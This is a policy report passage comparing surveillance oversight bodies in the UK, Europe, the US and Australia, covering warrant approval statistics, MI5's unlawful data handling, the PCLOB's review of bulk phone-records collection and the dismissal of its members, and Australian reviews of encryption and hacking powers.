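| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk warrants of all kinds | 239 | 1 |
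| Examining a particular person's material from a bulk collection | 209 | 0 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer-client privilege | 144 | 3 |
| Identifying a journalist's source | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7,215** | **13** |

The commissioners refused one in every 555 applications. They also asked the applicant questions in 93 cases, and most of those applications succeeded after the agency supplied more information or revised them. Even if none of the refused applications were among those 93, the commissioners would have challenged fewer than 1.5% of applications. The US court's rate of 39% in 2025 is not directly comparable, because the British count includes only requests that a minister or police chief has already agreed to. It excludes weak applications that Home Office officials sent back.

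Commissioners refused about 2% of requests to keep privileged material, against 0.03% of requests for targeted interception. For privileged material, the commissioner applies a different legal test, personally weighing the public interest in keeping the material against the public interest in confidentiality rather than reviewing a minister's decision. Three refusals are too few to prove that the test explains the gap, and the unusual sensitivity of privileged material could also explain it. But the gap is consistent with judges being less likely to refuse when they review someone else's decision.

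The commissioners' limited time may matter as well. In October 2024, IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's commitment from 90 days a year to 80. At the 2024 volume, each would have to decide roughly seven applications per day worked, on top of other duties. IPCO expected no loss of service.

Judges could not handle every request for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. IPCO's trained staff decide most of these requests. They aim to answer the most pressing ones they handle within six hours and routine ones within six working days. The police authorize the most urgent requests themselves. In 2025, IPCO received 349,097 applications and authorized 316,961, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The rest were not all refused, because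 staff return some applications for rework. These figures suggest that independent officials can check large numbers of requests one by one if each is fairly simple.

### Approval and inspection in one office

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Police and other law enforcement agencies accounted for 157 of them, the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence for 36, and the departments that issue warrants for four. Inspectors examine records and interview staff, sometimes with members of an expert technology panel. They can find out what an agency did with a warrant, which a judge reading the application cannot.

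Combining the two jobs lets information pass between them. IPCO is building a system in which a commissioner who approves a warrant can flag it for inspectors to examine later. This will give doubtful commissioners an option besides simply approving or refusing. Inspections also inform approvals. Before a police force can keep an undercover officer in place for more than 12 months, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report. A commissioner then decides on the renewal and can compare IPCO's findings with the force's account. Commissioners refused none of the 102 renewals in 2024, so any effect the inspections had must have come from what forces corrected beforehand.

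Combining inspection and warrant approval in one office also gives inspectors some leverage. An inspection report is mostly advice, but the agency will soon need the same office to approve its next warrant. This leverage has limits. In its report for 2025, IPCO disclosed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). Some may hold intercepted data. IPCO had raised the underlying problems several years earlier. GCHQ attributes the figure to poor record-keeping and says it has now carried out every recommendation. Refusing GCHQ's warrants over the missing devices would have been drastic, and commissioners approved all 27 bulk interception warrants that came before them in 2024.

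The same report describes an error that neither an approver nor an inspector was likely to prevent. GCHQ wrongly linked some members of the public to terrorism because an unusual internet application made its method of finding suspects unreliable. As a result, officers stopped people at ports or airports five times, detained them and copied the contents of their devices. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, and a commissioner reading the paperwork would have seen nothing wrong with it.

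Inspectors also depend on access. In 2023, the Foreign Secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority, and the government released them only in September 2024. A newer power lets the intelligence services examine datasets that other organisations hold. IPCO warned that auditing this access might often be technically impossible, or undesirable because it would leave a record of whom the services were interested in.

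The design also creates a conflict of interest, because inspectors who find that a warrant should never have been issued are criticising a colleague's decision as well as the agency's. The separate Investigatory Powers Tribunal offers some protection. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to it, and it can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy data and award compensation. But people rarely know they have grounds to complain. IPCO must tell a person about an error that caused them serious harm if disclosure is in the public interest, but it found no error that serious in 2024 and only four in 2025.

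### MI5's unlawful data storage

For years, MI5 had broken the rules on storing data it collected under warrants. It copied material into computer systems where it had too little control over who could see the data, how many copies existed and when staff deleted them. The systems held large datasets about people of no intelligence interest. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's published judgment identifies the systems only by labels such as "TE", for technology environment.

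When commissioners began approving MI5's warrants in 2018, they understood from MI5 that its arrangements for handling the data met the Act's requirements. Some people inside MI5 had known otherwise since at least 2016, but the agency did not brief IPCO until February 2019. Inspectors then spent a week examining the systems. In April, Sir Adrian Fulford, then Investigatory Powers Commissioner, concluded that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that its assurances to the commissioners were inconsistent with what it knew. He said MI5's use of warranted data was, in effect, in "special measures", and required stronger evidence of compliance before commissioners approved further warrants.

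The public learned the details that June through Liberty's court challenge to the Act. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports such litigation, says some MI5 staff had hidden the risk for years. Liberty and Privacy International, another campaign group, then took the matter to the tribunal, where MI5 conceded that it had broken the storage and deletion rules between 2016 and 2019 and should have told IPCO, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023).

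On January 30, 2023, the tribunal found serious failings at MI5 from late 2014 to April 2019 and blamed "widespread corporate failure" at the agency and the Home Office, Reuters (2023) reported. It also held that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries when approving bulk warrants from 2016 onwards. A later decision of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal records a further finding that MI5 had breached its duty of candour (its obligation to be open with the court) in an earlier case about its data. The campaigners had wanted a decade of warrants quashed, according to Computer Weekly's *MI5 unlawfully collected and held millions of people’s data*. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants.

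The case shows a weakness in having two approvers. Both rely on the same agency's account, so if it misleads the minister, it is likely to mislead the commissioner too. The Home Office was somewhat better placed than the commissioner, because it had enough warning that the tribunal faulted it for not asking more. The Act requires ministers to check the handling arrangements. It does not list those arrangements among the matters a commissioner reviews for an interception warrant, although careless storage makes any intrusion harder to justify.

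Once MI5 reported the problem, inspectors took about a week to establish what the approvers had missed for months. Before that, neither IPCO, which had existed since 2017, nor the earlier commissioners who inspected MI5 had uncovered it. After the inspection, the power to refuse the next warrant gave MI5 a strong reason to fix the problem.

Inspectors can be misled too, as a more recent case shows. MI5 has a policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. It told two courts that it had kept to this policy over a man known as Agent X, although one of its officers had disclosed the man's role to a BBC journalist. It also gave IPCO the same false assurance twice, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Leveson commented that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight". When IPCO's inspectors examined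 MI5's handling of Agent X for themselves in 2022, they found significant failings, which MI5 then had to correct, but IPCO was misled where it relied on MI5's word.

### Big Brother Watch and the case for all three checks

The European Court of Human Rights has considered whether strong later checks can make up for the lack of independent authorization at the start. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which arose from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, concerned the law before the 2016 Act, under which a minister alone authorized bulk interception. In 2018, a chamber of the court held that independent authorization was desirable but not essential. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can rehear important cases, disagreed in May 2021.

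The Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, and divided the process into four stages. An agency first collects and briefly stores large volumes of messages, most of them from people of no interest to it. It then filters them with "selectors", such as an email address or phone number. Analysts read some of the results, and finally the agency keeps, uses or shares the product. The intrusion grows at each stage, as the agency focuses on particular people.

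The court's earlier wiretap safeguards did not fit this process well, because they require the law to define which offences and which people may justify surveillance, and bulk collection often begins without a suspect. The Grand Chamber therefore called for "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and the operation must be subject to three independent checks.

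The first is authorization at the outset, when the agency defines the operation's purpose and scope. This is the best opportunity to stop overly broad collection, since afterwards the agency has the data. The approving body must be independent of the government but need not be a court. It must know the operation's purpose and which communication routes the agency will probably tap.

An approver at that point cannot examine every selector, because there may be thousands and they change constantly. The court required the application to identify at least the types of selector, and the agency to approve internally any selector tied to an identifiable person. While the operation runs, an independent supervisor must be able to check the agency's actions against detailed records it keeps at each stage.

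Review afterwards offers a remedy to people whose messages an agency has intercepted. Most of them will never be notified, so the court wanted the remedy to be open to anyone who suspects interception. The reviewing body must be able to give binding orders, for example to end unlawful interception or destroy the material.

The court praised two after-the-fact checks in the old British system, the independent commissioner who audited interception and the tribunal that heard complaints. All 17 judges still found a violation of the right to privacy, because these checks did not make up for three gaps in how interception was authorized. Ministers had authorized the warrants, the applications had not identified the types of selector, and nobody had separately approved selectors linked to individuals.

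Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that there was a violation but thought the ruling too lenient. They objected that the majority's overall assessment left it unclear which safeguards a state could never do without. They also doubted that an agency's own staff should approve the selectors aimed at particular people. At that stage, bulk surveillance most closely resembles an ordinary wiretap, which an outsider normally approves.

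Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and rejected bulk interception of people not under suspicion. He thought a judge should authorize surveillance from the start and control it throughout, and said the majority had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". They disagreed partly about what early approval can achieve. The majority thought an independent body could usefully limit a programme without knowing whom it would affect, while Pinto de Albuquerque thought approval without a suspect protected people very little.

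The court also split 12 to 5 over intercepted material that Britain receives from foreign intelligence services. The majority found the existing rules adequate. The dissenters wanted prior independent authorization for this material too, since a government could otherwise avoid the check by asking an ally for the data. Governments could avoid a check on compute monitoring in the same way if allies pooled their chip records, though no court has ruled on that.

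The double lock now provides the independent approval that the old British system lacked, and commissioners must also approve searches of bulk material that are meant to identify journalists' sources. How much this approval limits the intelligence services depends on what the warrant specifies. A bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material. IPCO reported that the services include the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody had ever applied to modify one. It thought some of the descriptions might be too general, but that the services might need broad ones to respond quickly in a crisis.

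## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: review of programmes already running

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examines American counterterrorism programmes and advises the President and Congress on them, but cannot stop them. In its best-known report, published in January 2014, the Board concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been approving that programme since 2006, so prior authorization and after-the-fact review can be compared on the same facts.

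### A right to see files and a duty to advise

The 9/11 Commission thought the government's growing powers called for stronger checks, and it proposed a board inside the executive branch as one of them (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Congress created the board in 2004 and placed it in the White House, where the President could remove its members at will. One member resigned in 2007 after White House staff heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. That year Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch.

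The 2007 statute provides for a full-time chair and four part-time members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate for staggered six-year terms. They may stay for up to a year after a term ends (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). No more than three may belong to the same party. Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs three members to conduct business.

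The board can demand relevant records, including classified ones, from any executive agency and interview the agency's staff. If officials refuse without good reason, the board reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who must ensure that the board gets access. It can also ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside the federal government. A later amendment excluded covert action from these powers.

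The statute directs the board to advise on proposed laws and policies and to review how existing ones work in practice. The board must publish its reports to the President and Congress as far as secrecy allows, and the reports must list any proposal that the government carried out against its advice. It can impose no penalty other than publicity. Its remit also covers only efforts against terrorism, which suggests that it could not review a chip registry for enforcing export controls unless Congress widened the statute.

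### The bulk phone-records programme

In October 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the President's authority alone. In May 2006, the government asked the surveillance court to authorize the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe them "relevant to an authorized investigation".

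The court ordered phone companies to hand over records of essentially all their customers' calls every day. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Almost none of these calls related to terrorism, but the government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a complete set.

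Before an analyst looked up a number, the court's main safeguard required an NSA official to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. The analyst could then see the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. In the board's later example, if every number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers. In 2012, analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers, but those searches could expose the calls of a very large number of people.

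The court renewed its orders about every 90 days. By January 2014, 15 judges had approved the programme a total of 36 times. In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's disclosures made the programme public, a judge wrote the first full explanation of why Section 215 allowed it.

#### The rule that the NSA broke from the start

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers realised that the NSA was comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test. The NSA had been making these comparisons since the court's first order, while telling the court that it followed the rule. It explained that staff had understood the rule to cover only records already in the archive. It also admitted that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system.

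Judge Reggie Walton did not accept the explanation. In an order of March 2, 2009, he wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA continued its collection, but from then on it needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except to meet an imminent threat to life. This restriction lasted until September 2009, when the court was satisfied with the NSA's repairs and let NSA officials approve searches again.

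Walton also questioned whether the programme was worthwhile. The government had told him that nearly three years of collection had led the FBI to open three preliminary investigations, a result he did not find very impressive. He asked for a fuller account of the programme's value. The government supplied sworn statements from senior officials, and the court kept renewing the orders.

Search-by-search approval returned in February 2014, this time at President Obama's request, and remained until the programme ended. It was practical because there were few searches. But approving each search did not limit the collection itself, which was what the board objected to.

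#### The board's report of January 2014

After the leak, members of Congress and the President asked the board to look into the programme. Its staff and members read classified files, questioned intelligence officials, and held public sessions with civil liberties groups and former officials. James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, said at one of these sessions that a judge needs to hear both sides of a case.

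The board voted three to two that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The majority were chair David Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, a retired federal appeals judge. They thought the government's reading made the word "relevant" meaningless, since almost any large collection of records might contain something useful to some investigation. They also pointed out that the statute let the FBI obtain records, whereas the programme's records went to the NSA, and that it did not provide for a standing order to hand over records that did not yet exist. They also saw serious constitutional problems but did not base their conclusion on them.

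The board judged the programme's usefulness by examining about a dozen cases that officials had presented as successes. For each case, it asked what the phone records had added and whether the FBI already had that information or could have found it another way. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In one case, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. In most of the other cases, the records added detail about people investigators already knew, or suggested that a foreign plot had no American connection.

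Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, both former Justice Department officials, dissented. They considered the government's reading of the law reasonable, noted how many judges had accepted it, and thought the board should leave the legal question to the courts. They also thought the majority measured the programme's value too narrowly, because quickly ruling out an American link to a foreign plot also helps investigators. All five members supported tighter limits on the programme while it lasted, including searching two steps of contacts instead of three.

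### Why the court did not see it first

The board could make its finding on usefulness only after the programme had run for some time. In 2006, officials could only predict what the records would reveal, but by 2013 the board could trace actual cases through the files. The court had some of this evidence by 2009, and Walton rightly asked whether the programme was useful. But Section 215 required judges to decide only whether the records were relevant, and the answers to his question came from the agencies that wanted to continue the programme.

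The first application made clear that the government wanted nearly everyone's records, so a lawyer opposing it in 2006 could have made the majority's legal arguments, but nobody opposed it. Each renewal then followed earlier approvals, and a judge who refused one would have implied that several colleagues had authorised an illegal programme. The board had no earlier approvals of its own to contradict.

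The Board's members split three to two along party lines, so their vote does not prove the court wrong. Federal trial judges also split over the programme in December 2013. The best support for the majority came in May 2015, when a federal appeals court in New York unanimously held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. It was the first appeals court to rule on the question, and it had heard from both sides.

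Still, unlike the board, the court could issue binding orders, and it used one to restrict the NSA's searches within seven weeks of learning about the alert list. The board's report appeared seven years and eight months after the first approval, and the programme ran for another 22 months. In January 2015, the board pointed out that the administration could end the programme at any time without waiting for Congress, but the administration chose to wait.

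Much of the delay before the report came from the board's late start, not from the difficulty of the review. The rebuilt board had no working membership until August 2012. President Obama named two members in January 2011, but the Senate did not act, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that two would not have made a quorum anyway. Even once it had members, the board took up the programme only after the leak. An after-the-fact review can therefore come much later than its designers expect if nobody has to carry it out by a fixed date.

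### The 2015 reform and its successor programme

Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, which forced Congress to decide whether to renew it. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on June 2, banned bulk collection under that section. The phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order based on a specific term, such as a phone number, and a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. Each order could cover that number's contacts and their contacts. The law also created the surveillance court's panel of outside experts. The old programme ended on November 28, 2015.

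The board's report contributed to this result, but so did the leak, the New York ruling, a separate panel of presidential advisers and the expiry date.

The NSA still collected large volumes of records under the new rules. In 2017, it had 40 targets under this power and received more than 534 million call records, many of them duplicates. In 2018, it found that companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It could not separate them from the rest, so it deleted all the call records it had collected under this power since 2015. It suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

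The board's February 2020 report on this programme found that four years of collection had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information that the FBI did not already have. For years, judges had approved each search individually and kept it within a legal limit, but they did not have to assess what the searches achieved overall.

### Section 702 and the split of 2023

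The board has opposed only some of the programmes it has examined. In July 2014, it unanimously found that the core of Section 702 collection, which targets foreigners abroad, was lawful and valuable. It reviewed the programme again in September 2023, shortly before the law was due to expire. All five members still wanted Congress to renew the law, but they disagreed about searching the collected messages for information about Americans.

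The three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and LeBlanc, recommended that the surveillance court approve such searches before officials read the results, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. They wrote that the government had offered little to show the value of the nearly five million searches the FBI had made from 2019 to 2022. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, refused to join the report. They agreed that the FBI had misused its access and needed stricter controls, but thought court approval would be so slow and burdensome that agents would miss threats.

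After seeing how internal rules worked in practice, the reviewers recommended an additional prior check. Congress did not adopt it, and in April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The law that passed relied mainly on approvals and audits inside the government, which was closer to the position of the board's Republican members. But it also included some of what the board's majority wanted. It ended the NSA's authority to resume collecting messages that merely mention a target, and it banned most FBI searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime.

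The board's next report on Section 702 came out in early 2026, after the dismissals described below. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, this staff report concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable tools and that the reforms since 2023 were having positive effects on privacy. Around the same time, the surveillance court was objecting to filtering tools that got around limits on searches about Americans. The staff may have been right about the overall trend, but the board had not voted to adopt the report, and no one who had supported court approval in 2023 was still there to write a dissent.

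### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's Democrats. The email gave LeBlanc and Felten two days to resign or be dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the White House dismissed them along with Franklin, the chair. EPIC (2025) noted that the White House gave no reason. DiZinno's seat was already empty, so only Williams remained.

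The board had lost its quorum before, through departures and unfilled seats. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the board hurried to complete a classified review of the CIA in early 2017, before two members left. The board could not act as a body again until late 2018. In 2025, the President dismissed three sitting members, which left too few for the board to vote on anything.

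LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The case went to Judge Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-record searches 16 years earlier. On May 21, he ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. The statute does not state that the President needs a reason to dismiss a member, but Walton inferred that requirement from the board's structure and purpose. Otherwise, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

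Six weeks after the ruling, on July 1, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended it while the government appealed. The full court declined to reconsider the suspension, and in October it postponed the appeal until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

That case was *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not require the President to have a reason for dismissing the commission's members. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such a requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026),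 the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

The appeals court heard the board members' case on November 17, 2026, before Judges Henderson, Pillard and Edwards, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Recordings*. By early December it had not ruled, and Williams was still the board's only member.

Even a court victory would not restore the board's quorum. Walton's order allowed Felten to serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if LeBlanc returned, the board would have only two members. It would still need a third, whom only the President can nominate.

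### Can Congress protect an adviser from dismissal?

The removed members have to win two arguments: that the 2007 statute protects them, and that the Constitution allows it to.

Both sides base their statutory arguments on Congress's 2007 rewrite of the law. The members point out that Congress gave them fixed, staggered terms and deleted the wording that they served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Eleven lawmakers supported them, arguing that Congress had deliberately taken the board out of White House control and expanded its duties to Congress, as MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will, US* (2025) reports. The Justice Department replied that Congress would hardly have left such an important restriction to inference when it rewrote the statute so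 thoroughly, according to MLex (2025).

The judges who suspended Walton's ruling found the government's argument stronger. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), they wrote that Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims, whereas the board only analyses and advises. The judges were predicting the outcome of the appeal, not making a final decision, but their reasoning is hard to rebut because the statute has no provision on dismissal.

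The board's weakness helps the removed members' constitutional argument. *Slaughter* concerned an agency that issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies. The Supreme Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate of Congress "against private parties", and it declined to define the limits of that power. The board does not regulate, judge or sue anyone. The President can ignore its advice, so protecting its members from removal would take little control away from the President.

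The government can argue that the board belongs to the executive branch and that its members answer only to the President. Before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court recognised an exception for expert bodies without substantial executive power. That exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority in *Slaughter* said it was overruling anything left of that decision. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that in October 2026 the Court also declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. That is weak evidence about purely advisory bodies, since the labour board decides disputes between employers and workers.

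Congress could settle the statutory question by adding one sentence to the law, though it is uncertain whether the courts would uphold it. The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential influence, including a quorum rule, which stops an agency from acting without a certain number of members. Under such a rule, the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees and so leave an agency that regulates companies unable to act. In an oversight body, a quorum rule can instead increase the President's influence. The board already has one, which is why three dismissals left it unable to publish reports or open inquiries. Drafters who wanted a reviewer to keep working after dismissals could let the remaining members do both, although a President could still replace them all.

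The surveillance court's judges are much harder to remove than the board's members. They are ordinary federal judges, so the Constitution lets them serve "during good Behaviour" and Congress cannot cut their pay. Only impeachment by the House and conviction by the Senate can remove them, and a judge whose term on the surveillance court ends remains a regular federal judge. *Slaughter* does not affect this protection. Walton, who curbed the NSA's searches in 2009, was still a judge in 2025, while all three board members who called in 2023 for court approval of searches had lost their seats within 16 months.

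## Australia's national security legislation monitor: review of laws already in force

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) is a single official who reviews the country's security laws. The US board mostly examined particular programmes, whereas the monitor considers whether the laws themselves are still justified. In 2020 and 2025, the monitor reviewed surveillance powers already in force and concluded that they needed a stronger independent check before agencies used them.

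### One lawyer with access to secrets

Parliament created the office in 2010. Every monitor so far has been a lawyer, and Jake Blight, who took up the post in November 2023, was the first to do the job full-time. The monitor considers whether a law is still necessary, is proportionate to the threat, and protects individual rights well enough.

The monitor can choose what to review, although the Act makes some reviews compulsory. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)*, the Prime Minister, the Attorney-General and Parliament's intelligence committee can also refer a law for review. INSLM's *Australia’s definition of Terrorism to be examined in public hearing* explains that the monitor can see any relevant material, however secret, compel people to answer questions, and hold hearings in public or private. The Attorney-General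 must present each report to Parliament within 30 calendar days or 15 sitting days, whichever ends first.

The monitor does not investigate complaints or rule on individual operations. That is mainly the job of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who inspect agencies' records. If the police hacked the wrong computer, the Ombudsman could examine what went wrong, while the monitor might ask whether the law made such a mistake too easy. The monitor cannot cancel a warrant or change a law, and the government can reject the monitor's advice.

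### "Trust but Verify"

When a suspect's messages are encrypted, police with a warrant may obtain only unreadable data. In December 2018, Parliament hurried through a law, usually called the Assistance and Access Act, that created three instruments police and intelligence agencies can use to seek help from technology companies. The table shows who can issue each instrument and how often police forces and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC) used it in the two years to June 2025. The counts come from the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* and exclude use by intelligence agencies.

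| Instrument | Effect | Who issues it | Number in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Asks a company for voluntary help | Agency head | 118 |
| Technical assistance notice | Orders help that the company is already able to give | Agency head | 2 |
| Technical capability notice | Orders the company to build a new capability | Attorney-General, if the Communications Minister approves | 0 |

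Any help an agency seeks from a company must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. An agency cannot use a notice to avoid getting a warrant or to make a company create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The law does allow a company to introduce a weakness selectively into devices linked to a particular person.

A company that receives a notice can complain to an inspector or go to court. If the Attorney-General proposes a capability notice, the company can also insist that a retired senior judge and a technical expert assess it, but the Attorney-General still decides whether to issue it.

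Parliament's intelligence committee asked James Renwick, the monitor at the time, to review the law, and published the resulting report, "Trust but Verify", on July 10, 2020 (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, 2020). Agencies had not yet used some of the powers, so Renwick had to predict how those powers would work.

Renwick took written submissions and held public hearings. According to the overview of his INSLM report, *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, almost all the non-government submitters wanted a judge or an independent tribunal member to authorize compulsory notices, with court review afterwards. Several objected mainly that nobody independent took part in the decision. Government agencies answered that the existing conditions and oversight worked well. They also argued that a notice only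 makes data readable, and that obtaining the data still requires a warrant.

Renwick thought independent approval was necessary despite this distinction. He thought people need stronger safeguards online than in the physical world, because new technology can have wide and unknown effects and because so much depends on trust. Peter Leonard of the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had told a hearing that surveillance can weaken the trust of people whose own activities it does not affect. A capability notice could do this because, even if the warrant concerns one suspect, the company may have to alter software that many other people use. Whoever issued the warrant need not have considered them.

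The report recommended transferring the power to issue assistance notices from agency heads, and the power to approve capability notices from the Attorney-General, to an independent tribunal. The tribunal could also rule on technical questions, such as whether a change would create a systemic weakness. A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, would help approve notices and then monitor how the law worked. This resembles the British arrangement, in which one office both approves and inspects.

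Renwick found almost all of the law necessary and wanted to extend the notices to anti-corruption bodies. But he considered it proportionate "if, but only if" the government carried out his central recommendations.

The case for prior approval is less obvious here than for a secret wiretap. A company knows when it receives a notice and can challenge it, so later review does not depend on a victim discovering the harm. But the company's customers usually cannot know about the notice, and the company may prefer to cooperate rather than go to court. The small number of notices also weakens the argument that prior approval would be slow or expensive, at least for the police. The Australian Federal Police (AFP) gave its first two notices in 2023–24, and only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory powers before that, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical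 assistance*.

Agencies act almost entirely through voluntary requests, which Renwick would have left to them. A company may agree to a request partly because it expects a compulsory notice if it refuses, and one cannot tell from the published figures how often that happens. Making notices harder to get might also lead agencies to rely more on requests. This suggests that a compute law requiring approval for orders to cloud providers, but not for informal requests, would have the same gap.

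The Attorney-General said in 2020 that the government would not respond until the parliamentary committee had finished its own review of the law, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. The committee later completed that review. Labor introduced a bill to amend the law while in opposition and has governed since May 2022. Yet in 2024–25, agency heads could still issue assistance notices and the Attorney-General could still issue capability notices, so the law remains disproportionate by Renwick's test.

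### Who should approve a hacking warrant?

The Surveillance Legislation Amendment (Identify and Disrupt) Act 2021 gave the AFP and the ACIC three new kinds of warrant. A data disruption warrant lets officers alter or delete data on a computer to frustrate a crime. A network activity warrant lets them collect intelligence on an online group, which can include anyone who uses the same electronic service as a suspect. An account takeover warrant lets them take control of an online account to gather evidence.

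All three normally require approval from someone outside the agency. In an emergency, a senior officer can authorize data disruption but must seek outside approval within 48 hours. Blight's task therefore differed from Renwick's, because the law already required an independent check beforehand and he had to judge whether that check was adequate.

Before the bill passed, Parliament's intelligence committee advised in August 2021 that superior court judges should issue the warrants, that the monitor should review the powers and that the powers should expire after five years, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021). The final law included the review and an expiry date of September 4, 2026, but did not require superior court judges to issue the warrants. Magistrates issue account takeover warrants. Judges or members of the Administrative Review Tribunal, a body that reconsiders government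 decisions, can issue the other two types of warrant.

The law required the review, so the monitor could begin without a leak, whereas the US board had in effect waited for one before reviewing the phone-records programme. Blight held public hearings in February 2025, took evidence in private and read classified reports that had been made to ministers. The government received the report in July 2025 and tabled it on September 1, according to the Law Council of Australia (2025).

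Brookes reports in *Hacking powers handed out without safeguard, review finds* that agencies had obtained fewer than 50 of the warrants in the first three years, and that nobody had refused an application. The warrants were known to have led to only one arrest. Arrests are a poor measure of whether the powers work, because police use data disruption when a prosecution is not feasible, and prosecutors generally cannot use network activity intelligence as evidence. Blight was satisfied that the powers had helped to disrupt serious crime, including in cases where other warrants would probably have failed.

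Blight was much more critical of the people who approved the warrants. The Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25* lists 59 judges and 51 tribunal members who were available to issue such warrants that year. Yet a small group of tribunal members had issued every data disruption and network activity warrant before the review. They did this on top of their normal work, without relevant training or technical advice. Blight called the reliance on them "inappropriate and unsustainable" and warned that it left the system open to accusations of forum shopping, in which an agency takes its request to the approver most likely to agree.

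He also thought the warrant process was out of date. It developed from warrants to search a house, whose occupant usually learns of the search and can contest it in court. The warrants under review are secret and can reach many people's data, and police rarely use the results in evidence, so the people affected have almost no chance to challenge them.

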